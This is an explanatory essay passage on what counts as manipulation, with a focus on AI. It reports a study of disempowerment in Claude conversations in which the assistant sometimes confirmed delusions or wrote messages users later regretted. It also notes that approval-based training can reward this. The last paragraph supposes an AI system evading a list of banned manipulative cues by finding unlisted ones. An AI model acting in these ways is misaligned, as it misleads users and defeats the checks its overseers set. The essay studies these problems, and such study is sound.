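People also manipulate themselves to carry out their own plans. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) includes among its examples of everyday manipulation someone who sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast to get herself out of bed. She made the plan, knows about the trick, and wants to get up.

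### Disempowerment in conversations with an AI

The largest study of lost agency in AI use combines parts of these criteria. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. They state that acting effectively is not enough to avoid disempowerment, since someone can act effectively on values that are not authentically hers.

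Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which gives her a false belief. Or she might know all about the forest's endangered species but be pressured into a view about the economy that conflicts with her own values. Or she might keep both her knowledge and her values, but submit a public comment that an AI drafted and that does not express her position. Only the first case involves a false belief about the forest.

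The researchers could not determine people's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the rates of "severe" ratings from a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
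|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each category. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

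Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found them for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and then regretted it. A typical remark was "It wasn't me." The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but they could have detected it only if a user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

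These rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still have disagreed. Claude models were also judging conversations with Claude. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other models and other companies' users may behave differently.

Another weakness of the measure of value judgement distortion is that it records how far people delegate moral judgements to the AI, not whether the resulting judgements conflict with their values. If a woman asks the AI whether she treated her sister fairly and gets the answer she would have reached on her own, she has delegated a judgement, but the result is not inauthentic. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself.

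It is also unclear whether these conversations involve manipulation. Anthropic writes that the users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask what to do and usually accept the answer. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but the paper's descriptions support this claim. In cases of action distortion, users typically asked for a script and Claude wrote one. If such a user loses some control over her life, it is not because anyone tried to take it from her. A definition that counted every loss of agency as manipulation would therefore be too broad.

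The study also shows that a person's immediate approval can be misleading. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted got a smaller share. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated their conversations more favourably than average, perhaps because they had not discovered the mistake.

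This matters for training, since developers often reward models for responses that people like. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know whether the cause was the models, the users, or which users chose to leave ratings.

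### Whether the concept rests on a mistake about free will

Byrnes suspects that definitions of manipulation fail for a deeper reason. He argues that people usually think of a choice as coming from a free will that nothing else caused. The better someone can explain a choice by earlier causes, the less free it feels. Even hunger can feel like an outside force once we think of it as the effect of a hormone released by an empty stomach.

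On his account, people judge manipulation by tracing an action back to the free will that started it. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action to his will rather than hers. We assign responsibility similarly. Someone who brainwashes another person into wanting to rob a bank is at least partly responsible for the robbery.

But every choice has earlier causes, including the person's upbringing, her biology and what other people have told her, so no choice starts with her if we trace it back far enough. Byrnes concludes that the ordinary concept of manipulation belongs to a mistaken picture of the mind. He currently guesses that the concept has no precise definition, or at least none that would help him design powerful AI systems that don't manipulate people. He expects that as a system learned to predict people better, it would rely less on this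 picture, so a wish to avoid manipulation would restrain it less.

He adds that people call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they do not. This is partly right, but approval can't be the whole difference, since we can approve of what Irving did for Tonya and still call it manipulation.

One commenter on the post objected that someone can want something even if the want has a cause. In control theory, a system controls for a target if it acts to reduce the gap between the target and how things are. A thermostat does this, and nobody thinks its target is uncaused. Byrnes answered that a muddled everyday concept can overlap with a precise one, and that arguing about whether they are really the same is pointless. The objection also does little to help with Ada's case, because a thermostat that someone resets from 20 degrees to 25 controls for 25 just as well.

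Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this account, one agent tells another falsehoods or partial truths, which predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves his preferences. This describes deception well, but it leaves out manipulation without false beliefs. As a third commenter noted, if someone is already mistaken or has unsettled preferences, others can probably manipulate her while only making her beliefs more accurate.

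The most persuasive reply came from someone who agreed that no sharp line separates manipulation from helpful information, because people have no fixed long-term goals that would determine one, but who thought human judgement could still tell them apart well enough to give decent results. People reliably apply many concepts they can't define, such as rudeness. But Byrnes's worry about AI remains, because a system could gradually change the human judgements that are supposed to restrain it.

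Compatibilists say that a choice can be free even if it has earlier causes. According to *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore 2024), their conditions for a free choice include that the person wants to perform the action, identifies with it, and would respond to reasons against it. If compatibilists are right, a choice can be Janice's own even though her upbringing helped cause it, and Byrnes's argument loses much of its force.

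The best-known opponents of compatibilists argue from cases of manipulation. In a common version of the argument, which De Marco and Cyr survey in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, we imagine that manipulators cause someone to meet all the compatibilist conditions for responsibility. She seems not to be responsible for what she does. If she doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person whose choices have ordinary causes, then ordinary people aren't responsible either.

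Some compatibilists reply that the woman is responsible after all, while others look for a relevant difference. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that another agent's direct intervention makes the causal process behind the action deviate from the one by which people normally act, so the result is not an exercise of her own intentional agency. This could distinguish a brain implant from an upbringing without assuming that anyone's will is uncaused. It is less useful for guilt trips, because Janice surely cancelled her holiday intentionally.

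Byrnes's argument is therefore a serious problem for the idea that an influence is acceptable if the choice remains the person's own, but a less serious one for process-based criteria. One surgeon chose his words to be clear and the other chose them to earn a fee. Both choices had earlier causes, but we can describe the difference between them without supposing that either surgeon has an uncaused will. This doesn't settle whether anyone could build the distinction into an AI system's motives.

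### Treating a person as a mechanism

Cohen also doubts that manipulation has a definition, but his reason is that it takes too many forms. His list includes conditioning, flattery, leading questions, ignoring someone, wearing someone down, and offering plausible arguments that the manipulator does not accept. He comes to this view after reviewing the main attempts to say what these forms have in common.

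He proposes instead that manipulation is a cluster concept, built around the idea of treating a person as a mechanism. A cluster concept has a set of typical features, and something falls under it by having enough of them, even if no feature is present in every case. The usual example is "game". Many games have rules, competition and winners, but a child bouncing a ball against a wall may be playing a game without any of these.

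The central idea fits the history of the word. "Manipulate" comes from the Latin for "hand", and an orthopaedist still manipulates a fracture. According to the earliest record Cohen cites, English speakers have used the word for controlling other people's minds only since about 1828.

Treating someone as a mechanism means asking what input will produce the desired output. The seller asks which scent raises the price, and Mike asks what will keep Janice at home. James gave Jacques sound arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques would kill himself. The idea fits even this case, because James relied on Jacques's reasoning only as one relies on a machine to do what it always does.

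An anaesthetist treats her patient's body as a mechanism, with his consent, and does not manipulate him, so treating someone this way is not enough for manipulation. A cluster account can allow for this, because her conduct lacks the other typical features of manipulation. But this flexibility makes the account hard to test. When a case doesn't fit, a defender of the account can usually say that the case has too few of the features, or too many. Cohen reasonably answers that we should expect some vagueness in social concepts, and that counterexamples do not refute an account that was never meant to give strict conditions. Someone who wants to prove that a system does not manipulate its users still needs to know where the boundary lies.

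### Definitions for particular purposes

Barnhill, the philosopher Sophie Gibert and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think a partial definition can be good enough for a particular purpose, even if nobody finds one that covers every case. Sunstein, for example, counts an influence as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" is vague, but the definition still helps a regulator focus on the right features of an advertisement or a government nudge.

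Several of the definitions already described look better on this view. Kenton and colleagues' broad definition suits flagging conversations for review, because a person can dismiss the innocent ones. Tarsney wanted a standard for AI systems that avoids questions about their intentions, so the example of the two surgeons need not count against it. The European Union's AI Act prohibits only techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That restriction suits a law with heavy penalties, though it would make no sense in an account of what Hansel did to Gretel.

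A definition used to punish companies has to be narrower than one used to flag conversations, even if it then misses some manipulation. A compromise could be too broad for courts to use and still miss conversations that reviewers need to flag.

A partial definition works best when the people bound by it are not looking for its gaps. Most surgeons who have to give both the survival rate and the death rate will not look for a third wording that gets more patients to agree. An AI system that a company trains to get people to agree could try thousands of wordings. If the company penalised it for using any cue on a list of manipulative cues, it might learn to use one that was not on the list.
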